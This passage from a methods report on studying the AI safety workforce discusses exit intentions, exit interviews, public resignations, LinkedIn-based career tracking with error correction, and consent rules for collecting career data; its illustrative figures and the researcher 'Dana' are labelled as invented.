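Because the 2026 survey was anonymous, researchers can't follow up with the 45 percent to see whether they leave. Figures for American workers suggest that thinking about leaving is much more common than leaving. SurveyMonkey found that 60 percent of workers who were struggling or burnt out had seriously considered quitting in the previous three months, as had 22 percent of those who were doing well or coasting. According to BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026), 1.9 percent of workers quit that month, or about 6 percent over three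 months at the same rate.

This comparison uses different people and different methods, so it does not show whether the people who considered quitting were the ones who quit. To find that out, researchers have to ask people about their plans and then track whether they leave. The numbers below are invented to illustrate what an AI safety panel might find after a year. "Likely" means the person put their chance of leaving the field at 50 percent or more.

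| Answer in October 2026 | Workers | Out of the field in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to leave | 80 | 24 (30 percent) |
| Unlikely to leave | 320 | 16 (5 percent) |

In this example, people who said they were likely to leave were six times as likely to do so as the other respondents, but 56 of those 80 people stayed. Of the 40 people who left, 16 had not expected to. Counting stated intentions as exits would have doubled the estimate of how many people left.

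Changes in intention to leave need similar care. If the number who expect to leave rises from 80 to 100 the next year and the percentages in the last column stay the same, the expected number of exits rises from 40 to 45. The share of workers who expect to leave would rise by five percentage points, but the expected exit rate would rise by only about one. A funder who saw that a quarter of the workforce planned to leave might expect many more exits than that.

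Some people leave their jobs without planning to. Quits made up about 60 percent of departures from American jobs in July 2026, and layoffs and discharges made up most of the rest. The share of unplanned exits could be higher in AI safety, where many people depend on short grants and fixed-term contracts. A model that predicts exits should therefore include the date each person's funding ends as well as whether they intend to leave.

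The people who planned to leave may also be the hardest to reach a year later. If the 24 who left in the example ignored the second survey while everyone else answered, nobody who planned to leave would appear to have left. Researchers need to find out what happened to people who stop answering before they judge how well stated intentions predict departures.

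## Interviewing people who leave

A worker survey can show that someone who expected to stay has left, but one answer on a form seldom explains what happened. In an exit interview, held when someone is leaving or has just left, a researcher can ask about the reasons, the order of events and what would have changed the person's mind. The order matters because two people who both choose "a better offer" may have left under different circumstances. One may have been content until a bank contacted them, while the other had argued with a manager for six months and was already applying to banks. A raise might have kept the first person but probably not the second.

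Interviews can't produce an exit rate, because interviewers meet only people who leave and miss many of those. Some people quit with so little notice that their employer has no chance to interview them, according to Advisory Board's (2019) summary of work by the management researchers Klotz and Bolino. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* (König, Richter and Isak) reports a survey of 164 German workers who had resigned, only 41 percent of whom had had an exit interview. Whether they had one depended partly on how they had resigned, and the researchers had predicted that employers would favor people who left politely.

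A better approach is to get the exit rate and the reasons for leaving from different sources. *Healthcare workforce mobility and organisational turnover in Sweden, 2014–2024* does this for a regional health service with more than 50,000 employees. It takes turnover rates from personnel registers and reasons from an exit survey that about 60 percent of leavers answered. An AI safety study could count exits through its panel and use interviews to explain them.

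### How answers depend on who asks and when

The best-known test of exit interviews is a 1985 study by Zarandona and Camuso. They telephoned former employees 18 months after their exit interviews and found that the answers had changed significantly, according to *A Diversity Exit Interview/Survey for the Military* (Knouse, 2001).

Zarandona and Camuso concluded that the first answers were distorted, since former employees had no reason to hide anything. But some people may have changed their minds, for example because a good manager in their next job made the previous manager look worse. Two answers 18 months apart don't show whether someone hid a complaint at first or only formed it later.

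Knouse also describes an earlier study at a women's clothing manufacturer, where 59 percent of people gave different answers in a follow-up than in their exit interview. The most accurate answers came from people who left for reasons unrelated to the company, such as a spouse's new job in another town.

Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, compared three accounts of the same 278 departures from an American university. One came from the personnel files, another from a questionnaire to supervisors, and the third from a questionnaire that former employees received at home three to 15 months after leaving. The figures are percentages of all the reasons in each source:

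| Reason | Personnel files | Supervisors | Former employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay or a career opportunity | 30.7 | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| Moving away | 15.0 | 13.9 | 10.1 |
| Personal factors | 11.3 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Working conditions | 0.4 | 4.1 | 7.6 |
| Supervision | 0.4 | 0.3 | 9.5 |

About 44 former employees blamed their supervision. The personnel files and the supervisors' questionnaires each contained a single such case.

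Time was probably not the main cause of this gap. Supervisors filled in the personnel form, which allowed only one reason per person and required an explanation for some awkward reasons, such as dissatisfaction with supervision. Former employees gave an average of 1.67 reasons each. Campion did not question them on the day they left, so his results can't show whether they would have been less frank then. About 38 percent of those with a known address did not return the questionnaire.

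People also seem more willing to complain about some things than others. Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988), in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews*, asked 99 employees how they felt about 12 aspects of work and how much of those feelings they would reveal, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Those with a lower opinion of their supervisor scored 3.48 on revealing it, compared with 4.26 for those with a higher opinion. For pay, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. These employees had not resigned and were predicting what they would do, but if people who leave behave the same way, exit interviews will pick up complaints about pay more reliably than complaints about managers.

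The obvious remedy is to use an interviewer from outside the organization. Giacalone and colleagues cite a study by Hinrichs in which, over three years, the reasons managers heard in exit interviews did not match those in questionnaires mailed afterwards. According to Knouse, Hinrichs also found that leavers told an outside interviewer different things than they told management.

Giacalone (1988), in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview*, is more skeptical of outside interviewers. He asked 99 workers to imagine they had resigned, and randomly told them whether they trusted and liked the personnel manager who would interview them. Those who imagined a trusted interviewer were more willing to talk about eight of 12 topics, while imagined feelings about the company clearly affected only one. Giacalone inferred that an unknown interviewer would help little, but his experiment compared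 only trusted and distrusted managers, not strangers. His suggestion that leavers should choose their interviewer is easier to defend.

Most employers do little of this. In the German survey, the direct supervisor conducted 81 percent of the exit interviews. Johns surveyed 57 Australian practitioners for *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process* and found that 87.5 percent held the interview on the last day of work. About 90 percent thought leavers were at least somewhat honest.

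An employer's exit interview may also affect what people later tell researchers. König and colleagues found that people who had been given one felt more committed to their former employer and were less willing to complain about it. Perhaps employers mainly interviewed people who were leaving on good terms, but the interview itself may also have made some people less willing to complain. Researchers should therefore ask whether the employer held an exit interview and who conducted it.

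There is also a case against waiting. Tellez's thesis on exit surveys, *Testing the Unfolding Theory of Turnover*, treats interviewing people after they have left as a flaw in earlier research. *Motives for early retirement of self-employed GPs in the Netherlands* surveyed doctors up to five years after they retired and predicted little error from the delay, citing evidence that people describe a job from five years ago as reliably as one from a few months ago. But that evidence is about how well people remember a job, which is different from remembering why they left it. Early answers may leave things out, while late ones may reflect what has happened since, so it makes sense to collect both.

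### Two interviews with the same person

The interviewer should work for the study and have no ties to the person's manager or funder. Ties may take some checking in a field this small, and letting each leaver choose between two or three interviewers would help. The first interview should take 20 to 30 minutes and happen within about two weeks of the person's last day. The second should happen about 13 months after that day, when researchers can also confirm whether the person has left the field under the twelve-month rule.

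Telephone or video calls should be good enough. For *Reaching a tipping point*, a study of nurse managers who had left their jobs, researchers interviewed four people face to face and three by telephone, and noticed no difference in content. They asked when thoughts of leaving had begun to grow and which situation had finally settled the decision. Both questions would suit the first interview with someone leaving an AI safety job:

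1. How did you come to leave?
2. When did you first seriously think about leaving, and what was happening at the time?
3. What finally made you decide?
4. Did you have another job or grant lined up before you decided?
5. What could your employer or funder have done to keep you?
6. Could anything have kept you in AI safety, even with another employer? (Only for people leaving the field.)
7. Which of the reasons on this list played a part? Please rank up to three.

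The list of reasons should be the one from the worker survey, with space for others. It comes last because it could suggest answers to people. Campion avoided the university's own categories for a similar reason and asked former employees two open questions, one about their primary reason for leaving and one about any others. Many listed several reasons when asked for the primary one, so it's useful to have people rank their reasons from a list afterwards.

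In the second interview, the interviewer asks the same questions again, and only then reads out the person's earlier answers and asks what has changed and why. Knouse describes a similar proposal, in which the organization also pays people for the follow-up. For each new reason for leaving, the interviewer should ask whether the person had already thought of it when they left. The answers give some idea of which reasons people had kept to themselves and which occurred to them later.

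Dana, the invented researcher who left an AI company's safety team for a bank in June 2025, shows how this could work. She has ignored her panel's questionnaire since October 2024, but she agrees to a phone call. In June 2025 she says that the bank pays better and that she will live closer to her parents. In July 2026 she says that her manager changed her project three times in a year, that she began applying for jobs after the second change, and that she now doubts her results affected any product. The researchers record her rankings and her explanations:

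| Reason | Rank in June 2025 | Rank in July 2026 | Dana's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Not mentioned | 1 | Kept quiet because she needed a reference |
| Doubts about whether the work is useful | Not mentioned | 2 | Came to this view after leaving |
| Pay | 1 | 3 | Mattered, but she would have stayed under another manager |
| Family or location | 2 | Not mentioned | Welcome, but not a reason to resign |

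From the first interview alone, the company might have concluded that it needed to raise salaries, but the second suggests that it should look at how the manager assigns projects. The researchers should keep both sets of answers, since a year of good management at the bank could also have biased Dana's later account.

Two coders should classify the answers to the open questions separately, without seeing the interviewee's rankings. One might code the changes of project only as management, while the other also codes doubts about the work. They then discuss the difference and agree on a final code. Campion's coders agreed on at least one reason for 92 percent of former employees but on the full set of reasons for only 70 percent. Counts of how many people mentioned each reason are therefore likely to be more reliable than analyses of how reasons combine.

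### Comparing leavers with people who stayed

Even an accurate list of complaints doesn't show which ones cause people to leave. Suppose that 40 people leave a field of 400 in a year, and researchers interview all of them and 80 randomly chosen people who stayed. These numbers are invented:

| Problem in the past year | 40 leavers | 80 stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor management | 20 (50 percent) | 40 (50 percent) |
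| Funding due to end within six months | 16 (40 percent) | 12 (15 percent) |
| Burnout | 14 (35 percent) | 20 (25 percent) |

Poor management is the leavers' most common complaint, but it is just as common among people who stayed. A report based only on exit interviews would not show this and would put poor management at the top. Funding that is about to run out is a less common complaint overall, but leavers report it much more often than people who stayed. The difference in burnout between the two groups could be due to chance in a sample this small.

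The panel's count of exits makes it possible to turn these shares into risks. If 15 percent of all 360 stayers had funding that was about to end, that is 54 people, plus the 16 who left:

exit risk with funding about to end = 16 / (16 + 54) ≈ 23 percent

exit risk for everyone else = 24 / (24 + 306) ≈ 7 percent

The same calculation for poor management gives 10 percent for people with the problem and 10 percent for people without it. Management may still be worth improving, at least for the sake of the people who stay.

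It helps to compare leavers with stayers who have similar roles and time in the field, because newcomers may both complain more about their pay and leave more often. But matching too closely can hide a real cause. If researchers compare each leaver with a colleague who has the same manager, bad management will be about equally common in both groups even if it drives many people out.

Stayers may also be less frank because they still work for the manager they are asked about. The same interviewers should therefore ask both groups the same questions and promise them the same confidentiality. *Testing job wellbeing indicators among community behavioral health workers* describes a health organization that received exit surveys from 35 of 61 leavers, held "stay interviews" with current staff, and used both to decide which aspects of wellbeing to measure.

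### What former staff may be unable to say

People who leave AI safety jobs often can't speak freely, though Zarandona and Camuso assumed that people who had left a job could. Many have signed a confidentiality agreement, which limits what they can reveal about the company, and some have signed a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize it.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticize the company, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and would change its paperwork. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

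Before OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, someone who had signed one could not have told an interviewer about a bad manager or explained why they refused to answer. A study that interviewed former OpenAI staff in both 2023 and 2025 might have recorded more criticism in 2025 simply because people were free to voice it.

Equity can affect when people leave and what they say. Employees usually earn their shares gradually and lose the unearned part if they resign, so some wait for a particular date to leave. Interviewers should ask about this, since the decision may have come months before the exit. Former staff who keep their shares may still need the company's permission to sell them while it is privately owned. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to go public, so some former employees may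 be especially careful about what they say until they can sell.

References may have a wider effect than shares, because they also matter to people who hold no shares. The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted a colleague's word more than credentials, and in a small field that colleague may also advise a funder. Someone who hopes to return to AI safety has reason to be polite about a former manager even after 18 months. People who have left for good may be freer to criticize, so interviews could make poor management look like a bigger cause of field exits than of moves between safety employers.

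Whistleblower laws offer little protection to people who give exit interviews. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks when they report serious dangers to the authorities or to particular people inside the company. A fellow on a stipend may not qualify. The law doesn't protect disclosures to a researcher, and it doesn't cover complaints about burnout or a broken promise about pay.

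Interviewers should tell people this before the interview begins and avoid asking for confidential details about models or security. Participants should be able to skip any question without giving a reason. The study could also ask employers to confirm in writing that former staff may discuss why they left. Some employers would refuse, but a list of those that agreed would help readers interpret the answers.

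As with unanswered surveys, researchers should report how many people skipped each question, because those who skip it may well have the most to complain about.

### Public resignations

A few people explain their departures publicly. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing irresponsibly toward superintelligence. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention to AI risk in the following days, fueled by both his resignation and AI company chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

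Public statements by people who leave are useful evidence about those people, but they are a poor sample of departures. People who leave because of a dispute over safety have a reason to address the public, while those who leave for better pay or because a grant ended usually do not. Suppose that 10 of 100 leavers go because of safety concerns, and that three of those 10 publish a statement, as does one of the other 90. Three of the four public statements would then be about safety, although safety concerns caused only a tenth of the departures. Journalists narrow the sample further by choosing which statements to cover. Public statements could also underrepresent safety concerns if the people with the strongest concerns have signed agreements not to criticize their employer.

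Coxon might not count as leaving the AI safety workforce. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he says he spent three years on pretraining research. Unless that work was mainly meant to reduce serious risks, a study would record his resignation as an employer exit by someone outside the field, whatever his reasons.

His case also shows why researchers need to interview people who stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade, but he didn't resign. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considers such public endorsements by current staff the main difference from earlier resignations. Fear of catastrophe alone therefore can't explain why one person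 left and the other stayed. Coxon's post suggests that people who leave and people who stay may also disagree about whether a careful company should take part in the race at all. An interviewer could ask both groups about that.

Even a long public letter can be hard to code. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying the world was in peril. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* points to his remarks about how hard it was to act on the organization's values, while Financial Express says he left to write and study poetry. Coders working from these articles could reasonably record his reason as unknown, disagreement with the employer, or a change of career.

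In the same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in a *New York Times* essay that objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Her reason is clearer, but coders would still have to decide whether her work there counted as AI safety.

Researchers should code public statements separately and leave them out of the interview totals. They can still invite the people who made those statements to an interview, since a statement written for millions of readers may leave out reasons such as exhaustion or a job offer. They should also record the date of every interview, because other leavers may be more likely to mention safety concerns after a resignation as prominent as Coxon's. Those leavers may feel freer to raise such concerns, or they may borrow that explanation for a decision they made for several reasons.

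## Tracking careers from public profiles

Few people publish a resignation letter when they leave AI safety, but many update their LinkedIn profiles. Researchers who use these profiles have to judge each career from a few lines written for recruiters and colleagues. Because only a minority leave in any one year, misjudging even a small share of careers can badly distort the estimated exit rate.

### From a name to a career state

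Researchers should start with a list of the people they want to track (a sampling frame) and look for each person's profile. Searching LinkedIn for everyone who mentions a particular fellowship is quicker, but it misses people who leave the fellowship off their profile, and those who have left the field may be more likely to do that. Suppose a program has 200 alumni, of whom 150 are still in the field (all numbers invented). If 120 of those 150 mention the program, and so do 25 of the 50 who left, the search will find 145 people, and estimated retention will be 83 percent instead of 75. Researchers who started from the program's admissions list would know that they still had 55 people to trace.

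A paper's author list is a convenient small sampling frame because it doesn't change when someone leaves their employer. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that 13 of the 29 authors on the paper about AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company. Jackson (2025), in *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, notes that only three of the 14 authors on a 2023 paper introducing Meta's Llama model still work there. Both examples come from articles about competition for staff, which would be unlikely to mention a paper whose authors had all stayed. An AI safety study should instead choose papers by a rule, such as including every safety paper at one conference in 2022.

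To match a person to a profile, researchers need at least two details besides the name, such as a university and an earlier employer. If they can't find a convincing match, they should record the career state as unknown. Where the law allows it, they save a dated copy of each profile, then another every October. Without these copies, they could not tell later that someone had reworded a job title or deleted a job.

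Two coders then classify each profile independently. They check unclear cases against staff pages, archived copies of those pages and recent publications. Finally, the researchers ask a sample of people to confirm or correct their own records.

Dana, the invented researcher who left an AI company's safety team for a bank in June 2025, would be a fairly difficult case:

| Snapshot | Latest job on Dana's profile | What the coders record |
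|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Member of technical staff at the AI company, from January 2024 | In the field, because she is an author of two of the safety team's papers |
| October 2025 | No change | In the field (wrong, because she left in June) |
| October 2026 | Data scientist at the bank, from 2025 | Outside AI since some time in 2025 |

The last snapshot shows that Dana moved in 2025 but not in which month. Her old job was still on her profile in October 2025, but she may have left long before she updated it, so the coders can't tell from the snapshots whether their October 2025 record was wrong. They can't confirm a field exit yet either, because if she left in December 2025, she had been away for only ten months at the last snapshot. If archived copies of the safety team's web page list her in May 2025 but not in August, the coders can place the exit between those months, confirm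 it and correct the October 2025 record.

### Two estimates of 80 percent

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the largest attempt so far to track AI safety fellows through public profiles, started from LinkedIn rather than admissions lists. Christopher Clay collected 647 records from nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Pivotal, and recorded which other fellowships people had done and whether they came before or after. About 11 percent had gone on to another fellowship. Among the larger programs, the share ranged from 7 percent at MATS to 20 percent at ERA. A retention study would count these people as still in the field during the second fellowship, though they might not have found a job.

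Clay also estimated that around 80 percent of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He used AI tools to extract the data, judged by eye whether each person's work counted, and describes the result as a rough indication. Two readers were surprised that the estimate was so high. It may be high partly because people who had left the field were less likely to mention the fellowship. The records also include people who were still in a fellowship, but this would make little difference unless there were many of them. If there were 50, removing them would lower the estimate only to about 78 percent.

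The dataset also has an inconsistency that a second coder might have noticed. Clay counted nine fellows who had moved directly between GovAI and IAPS, another policy fellowship, but his table shows that only four of the 12 IAPS fellows had done any other program. Perhaps some people with both programs on their profiles appear only under GovAI.

One reader asked how many alumni worked on capabilities at frontier companies, which develop the most advanced models. Clay estimated that 4.5 percent of the fellows, or about 30 people, worked at these companies and were not explicitly on a safety team. The estimate could include safety researchers with uninformative job titles and miss people who had moved from safety to capabilities without updating their profiles. It also leaves out capabilities work at other companies. MATS has said that eight of its alumni work in safety roles for every one in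 a capabilities role, which would mean about 10 percent are in capabilities if 80 percent are in safety.

The 80 percent that MATS reports for its own alumni is also loosely defined. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ryan Kidd said that these people had "gone on to get permanent jobs in AI safety". He included independent researchers who live on grants, and his wording could also cover someone who took a safety job and later left it. Kidd thought about 98 percent of fellows had work of some kind. If both percentages are right, about 80 of the 446 fellows had jobs outside AI safety and about nine had no work.

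Clay defended his results by pointing to MATS's similar ones, but the agreement is weak evidence. About a third of his records are of MATS fellows, so the two groups overlap, and neither estimate comes with a published rule for deciding what counts as AI safety work.

### A check of 129 people by computer and by hand

In 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and the Effective Altruism Forum, compared automatic matching with manual checking. It looked for signs that people who attended its 2020 online conference had since taken part in any of its projects. The automatic matching mainly compared encrypted email addresses.

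Among the attendees, 129 had said they worked for an effective altruism organization. The computer found that 57 percent of them had attended an event in 2021 and 40 percent had read a post on the Forum while logged in. Adding donations, online courses and answers to the 2020 EA Survey raised the share with any sign of engagement to 70 percent. The Centre's analyst then looked up the other 39 people on LinkedIn and their employers' websites:

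| Result of the check by hand | People |
|---|---|
| Still in the job they had listed | 16 |
| Known personally to the analyst as still involved | 8 |
| In a new job that the analyst counted as effective altruism | 5 |
| Had only been a volunteer or similar | 3 |
| No information | 1 |
| Had left and not started a new job in effective altruism | 6 |

The analyst counted everyone but the last six as retained, which gives 123 out of 129, or 95.3 percent. Leaving out the volunteers and the person with no information would hardly change the rate.

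However, the 95.3 percent does not measure how many people kept their jobs. Nobody checked the employment of the 90 people matched by computer, and reading a single forum post was enough for a match. Someone who had quit a charity to work at a bank could easily count as retained. In the manual check, the analyst could trace 35 people who had been employed in effective altruism, and six of them (17 percent) had left. People matched by computer had probably left less often, so the true exit rate was likely between 5 and 17 percent.

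The automatic results alone would have greatly overstated how many people had left. They showed 39 people, 30 percent of the group, as apparently gone, but only six of them had clearly left. The same approach could save an AI safety study a lot of work if the computer checked current jobs instead of general engagement. Coders could then check every apparent exit by hand and only a sample of the people who seemed to have stayed. Checking apparent exits can still take a long time in a larger group. The computer found no sign of engagement for 44 percent of all 1,091 conference attendees, which would have left about 480 people to look up.

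### Retention at AI companies

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate retention at AI companies. It calculated the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. The share was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta as a whole. Meta's AI staff have no separate company page on LinkedIn, so SignalFire could not measure their retention separately.

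This definition is sound because everyone in the starting group had time to complete two years. Press reports changed the definition. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes the 80 percent as retention among employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had joined a week earlier. Suppose a company hired 100 people 18 months ago and 300 six months ago, and 5 percent of each original group leaves every six months (invented numbers). The company still employs 370 of the 400 people it hired in the last two years, or about 93 percent, but only 80 percent of each group will complete two years.

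Jackson adds specific hiring dates, from 2021 to early 2023, but keeps the two-year period. SignalFire's own follow-up, *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), omits the period and mentions only "an 80% retention rate." Someone who took this as an annual rate would expect only 64 percent of new employees to stay for two years.

Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) points out that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because the companies are still fairly small and young. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) left emerging AI labs out of its three- and four-year comparisons because the labs lacked long-term data. Another reason for caution is that SignalFire invests in AI companies and publishes these reports partly to promote its own data platform.

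More importantly for AI safety, the figures cover whole companies. SignalFire (2026) gives no new retention figures for the AI labs, but it reports that human resources, recruiting, finance and legal staff together make up almost 17 percent of employees at six labs. The March 2026 count of four AI companies put full-time safety staff at about 3 percent. If a quarter of the safety staff left and everyone else stayed, company-wide retention would fall by less than one percentage point.

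Median tenure, a newer measure, is easy to confuse with retention. It is how long the typical current employee has been at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that median tenure at Anthropic is about nine months, mainly because the company has hired so quickly. A company that grew steadily from 100 to 300 people in a year would have a median tenure of nine months even if nobody had left.

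The other measure is the number of people who join a company for each one who leaves. Nolan's 2026 article uses data from Zeki, a British firm that tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies through public information. In 2025, this ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic and 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 to 1 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. A company can raise its ratio by hiring more people, even if just as many leave. With the growth rate, however, it is possible to work out how many left:

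exits / headcount at the start of the year = growth rate / (joiners per leaver − 1)

According to Zeki, the number of researchers and engineers grew by 152 percent a year at Anthropic and 97 percent a year at OpenAI. For every 100 people at the start of the year, the formula then gives about 7 exits at Anthropic (1.52 / 21) and 21 at OpenAI (0.97 / 4.7). These estimates are rough because the growth rates appear to be averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025. The estimates also include exits by people who joined during the year.

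Zeki's data do show where people went, which most employers can't report. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 percent joined Anthropic, 21 percent Meta and 14 percent OpenAI. To track the AI safety workforce, researchers would also have to find out which team each person joined.

### Errors in public profiles

Late profile updates are probably the most common problem, and they make the latest exit rate too low. Saved snapshots help correct this. Suppose researchers find 30 exits for 2025 when they check profiles in October 2026, and the total has risen to 40 by October 2027 (invented numbers). If people keep updating their profiles at the same speed, the researchers can multiply their October 2027 count of 2026 exits by 40/30. They should label that figure as provisional.

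SignalFire argues that large samples help reduce the effect of errors in individual profiles. This is true when the errors are random and cancel out. But if everyone updates their profile three months late, the estimate will be three months out of date regardless of sample size.

Missing dates are a problem when a person's exit could fall in either of two years. Researchers can ask the person, check archived staff pages, or treat the date as an interval. They should not assign every undated move to January, because that would create a false wave of exits at the start of each year.

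Job titles are often too vague to classify. One alumnus told MATS they had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and were trying to turn an idea from the program into a thesis project. Another was a postdoc on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. On LinkedIn, both might appear as university researchers, although only the first might count as in the field. Publications can help, but they often appear a year or more after the work, so a new safety paper doesn't prove that its author still does safety research.

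Moves between teams at the same company are harder to detect because the person's profile may not change. A change in the subject of their papers is sometimes a clue, but many companies publish little of their work. Researchers tracking careers may only be able to find out by asking the person or the employer. If they can't ask, they should say that their field exit rate leaves out most of these moves.

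Some people have no public profile or delete the one they had. This may be more common among people who do sensitive government work or worry about privacy than among fellows who are looking for jobs. A missing profile is not evidence that someone has left the field, so researchers should try to reach these people in other ways. Otherwise, the results will describe only people who are easy to find online.

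Coders can also record exits that never happened. They might not recognize a new safety nonprofit from its name, or might assume that someone who lists a "stealth startup" has left the field. A language model that reads the profiles could make the same mistakes, so researchers should test its decisions the same way they test human coders' decisions.

### Correcting the exit rate

Two numbers describe how well the coders detect exits. Sensitivity is the share of people who really left whom the coders record as having left. Specificity is the share of people who stayed whom the coders record as having stayed. Here is an invented field of 2,000 people in which 5 percent leave, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97:

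| | Recorded as having left | Recorded as having stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really left | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Really stayed | 57 | 1,843 | 1,900 |
| Total | 137 | 1,863 | 2,000 |

The study records 137 exits among 2,000 people, a rate of 6.85 percent, but 57 of those 137 people (about 42 percent) never left. The coders correctly classify about 97 percent of the people who stayed, but those people outnumber the people who left by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false exits.

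If researchers know the sensitivity and specificity, they can recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0685 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0385 / 0.77 = 0.05, or 5 percent.

The result depends heavily on the specificity. If the researchers wrongly assumed a specificity of 0.95, they would calculate a true rate of 2.5 percent, and if they assumed 0.93, they would get a rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. An error in the sensitivity matters less here. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.90 instead of 0.80 would give 4.4 percent.

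A small test can't measure specificity precisely enough. Suppose 200 people who stayed confirm their careers, and the coders classified 97 percent of them correctly. The margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so even if sensitivity were known exactly, the corrected exit rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent.

It would be better to contact all 137 people recorded as having left and a random sample of those recorded as having stayed. Contacting the first group removes the false exits. If everyone answered, the researchers would find that 80 of the 137 had really left. Suppose they also contact 300 of the 1,863 others and learn that three have left. Applying that 1 percent to the whole group gives about 19 missed exits, for a total of about 99 and an exit rate of 4.9 percent. With 437 short messages, the researchers would have greatly reduced the margin of error,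 putting the exit rate between about 4 and 7 percent.

Some people won't reply, so the researchers would have to rely on staff pages and other records for them, and report the lowest and highest possible exit rates, as in an alumni panel.

Coding accuracy can also change from year to year. In the example, if better instructions raised specificity from 0.97 to 0.98, the recorded exit rate would fall from 6.85 to 5.9 percent, although the same share of people had left. Researchers should therefore repeat the confirmation test in every wave.

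## Consent and the law on collecting career data

Messages asking people to confirm their career records would surprise anyone who didn't know that researchers were reading their profiles. Researchers running an alumni panel can avoid this by explaining the profile checks when people enroll. Researchers who track people outside a panel may not need consent, but in the European Union and the United Kingdom they need a legal basis for holding the data and usually have to tell people that they hold it.

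### What people agree to when they enroll

The enrollment form should explain the study's purpose, its sources, which records the researchers will link, how long the tracking will last, who can see names and how to withdraw. This fits into a short paragraph, such as:

> We want to find out how long people stay in AI safety work and why some leave. The study runs until October 2032. We will use your answers and, if you agree below, public web pages and the records of other training programs. Only the researchers who look up careers can see your name. Your program, employer and funders will not learn what you answered or whether you took part. You can withdraw at any time by email. We will then delete your record, but we cannot change totals that we have already published.

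Below it, the person makes separate choices, and no box starts out ticked:

| Choice | What the person agrees to | If they decline |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | A five-minute form every October | Researchers send no more forms |
| Profile checks | A yearly look at LinkedIn and staff pages for employer, job title and dates | The study relies on the person's answers |
| Record linkage | Matching with the lists of other training programs | The record stays separate, so the person may count twice |
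| Health questions | Storing answers about burnout, illness or sick leave | The form leaves these questions out |

With a single box for everything, someone who didn't want researchers reading their LinkedIn page would have to refuse the questionnaires too.

The form should also say what happens when someone stops answering. Dana, the invented researcher who moved to a bank, ignored her panel's questionnaire from October 2024 but never withdrew. If she had agreed to profile checks that continue whether or not she answers, the researchers could keep reading her profile. If her form mentioned only questionnaires, they should write to her before looking at her profile.

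Consent to a program's feedback form does not cover later career tracking. Someone who lets a fellowship use their comments to improve next year's course has not agreed to let anyone look up their job in 2031. EU law is more permissive about reusing the comments themselves. In April, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The guidelines presume that an organization may reuse data for scientific research even if it first collected them for another purpose. But this covers only data that the program already has. Every profile check collects new data, which need their own legal basis and notice.

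Researchers in 2026 cannot list every question that a panel will study by 2032. The EDPB accepts broad consent to an area of research if researchers follow ethical standards and add safeguards to compensate for the vague purpose. It also describes dynamic consent, in which researchers ask participants again as they plan each new project. A panel could combine the two by asking for broad consent to research on AI safety careers, then asking again before linking anyone's record to a funder's files.

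Consent means less when the organization asking for it also awards grants or places. A fellow who hopes for a six-month extension may tick every box, even if the form says that refusing has no effect. The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, and an imbalance of power counts against it. Programs should therefore confirm someone's place before mentioning the study. The form should go straight to researchers who have no say in admissions or funding, so that the program can't see who refused and hold it against them.

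### Holding data about people who never enrolled

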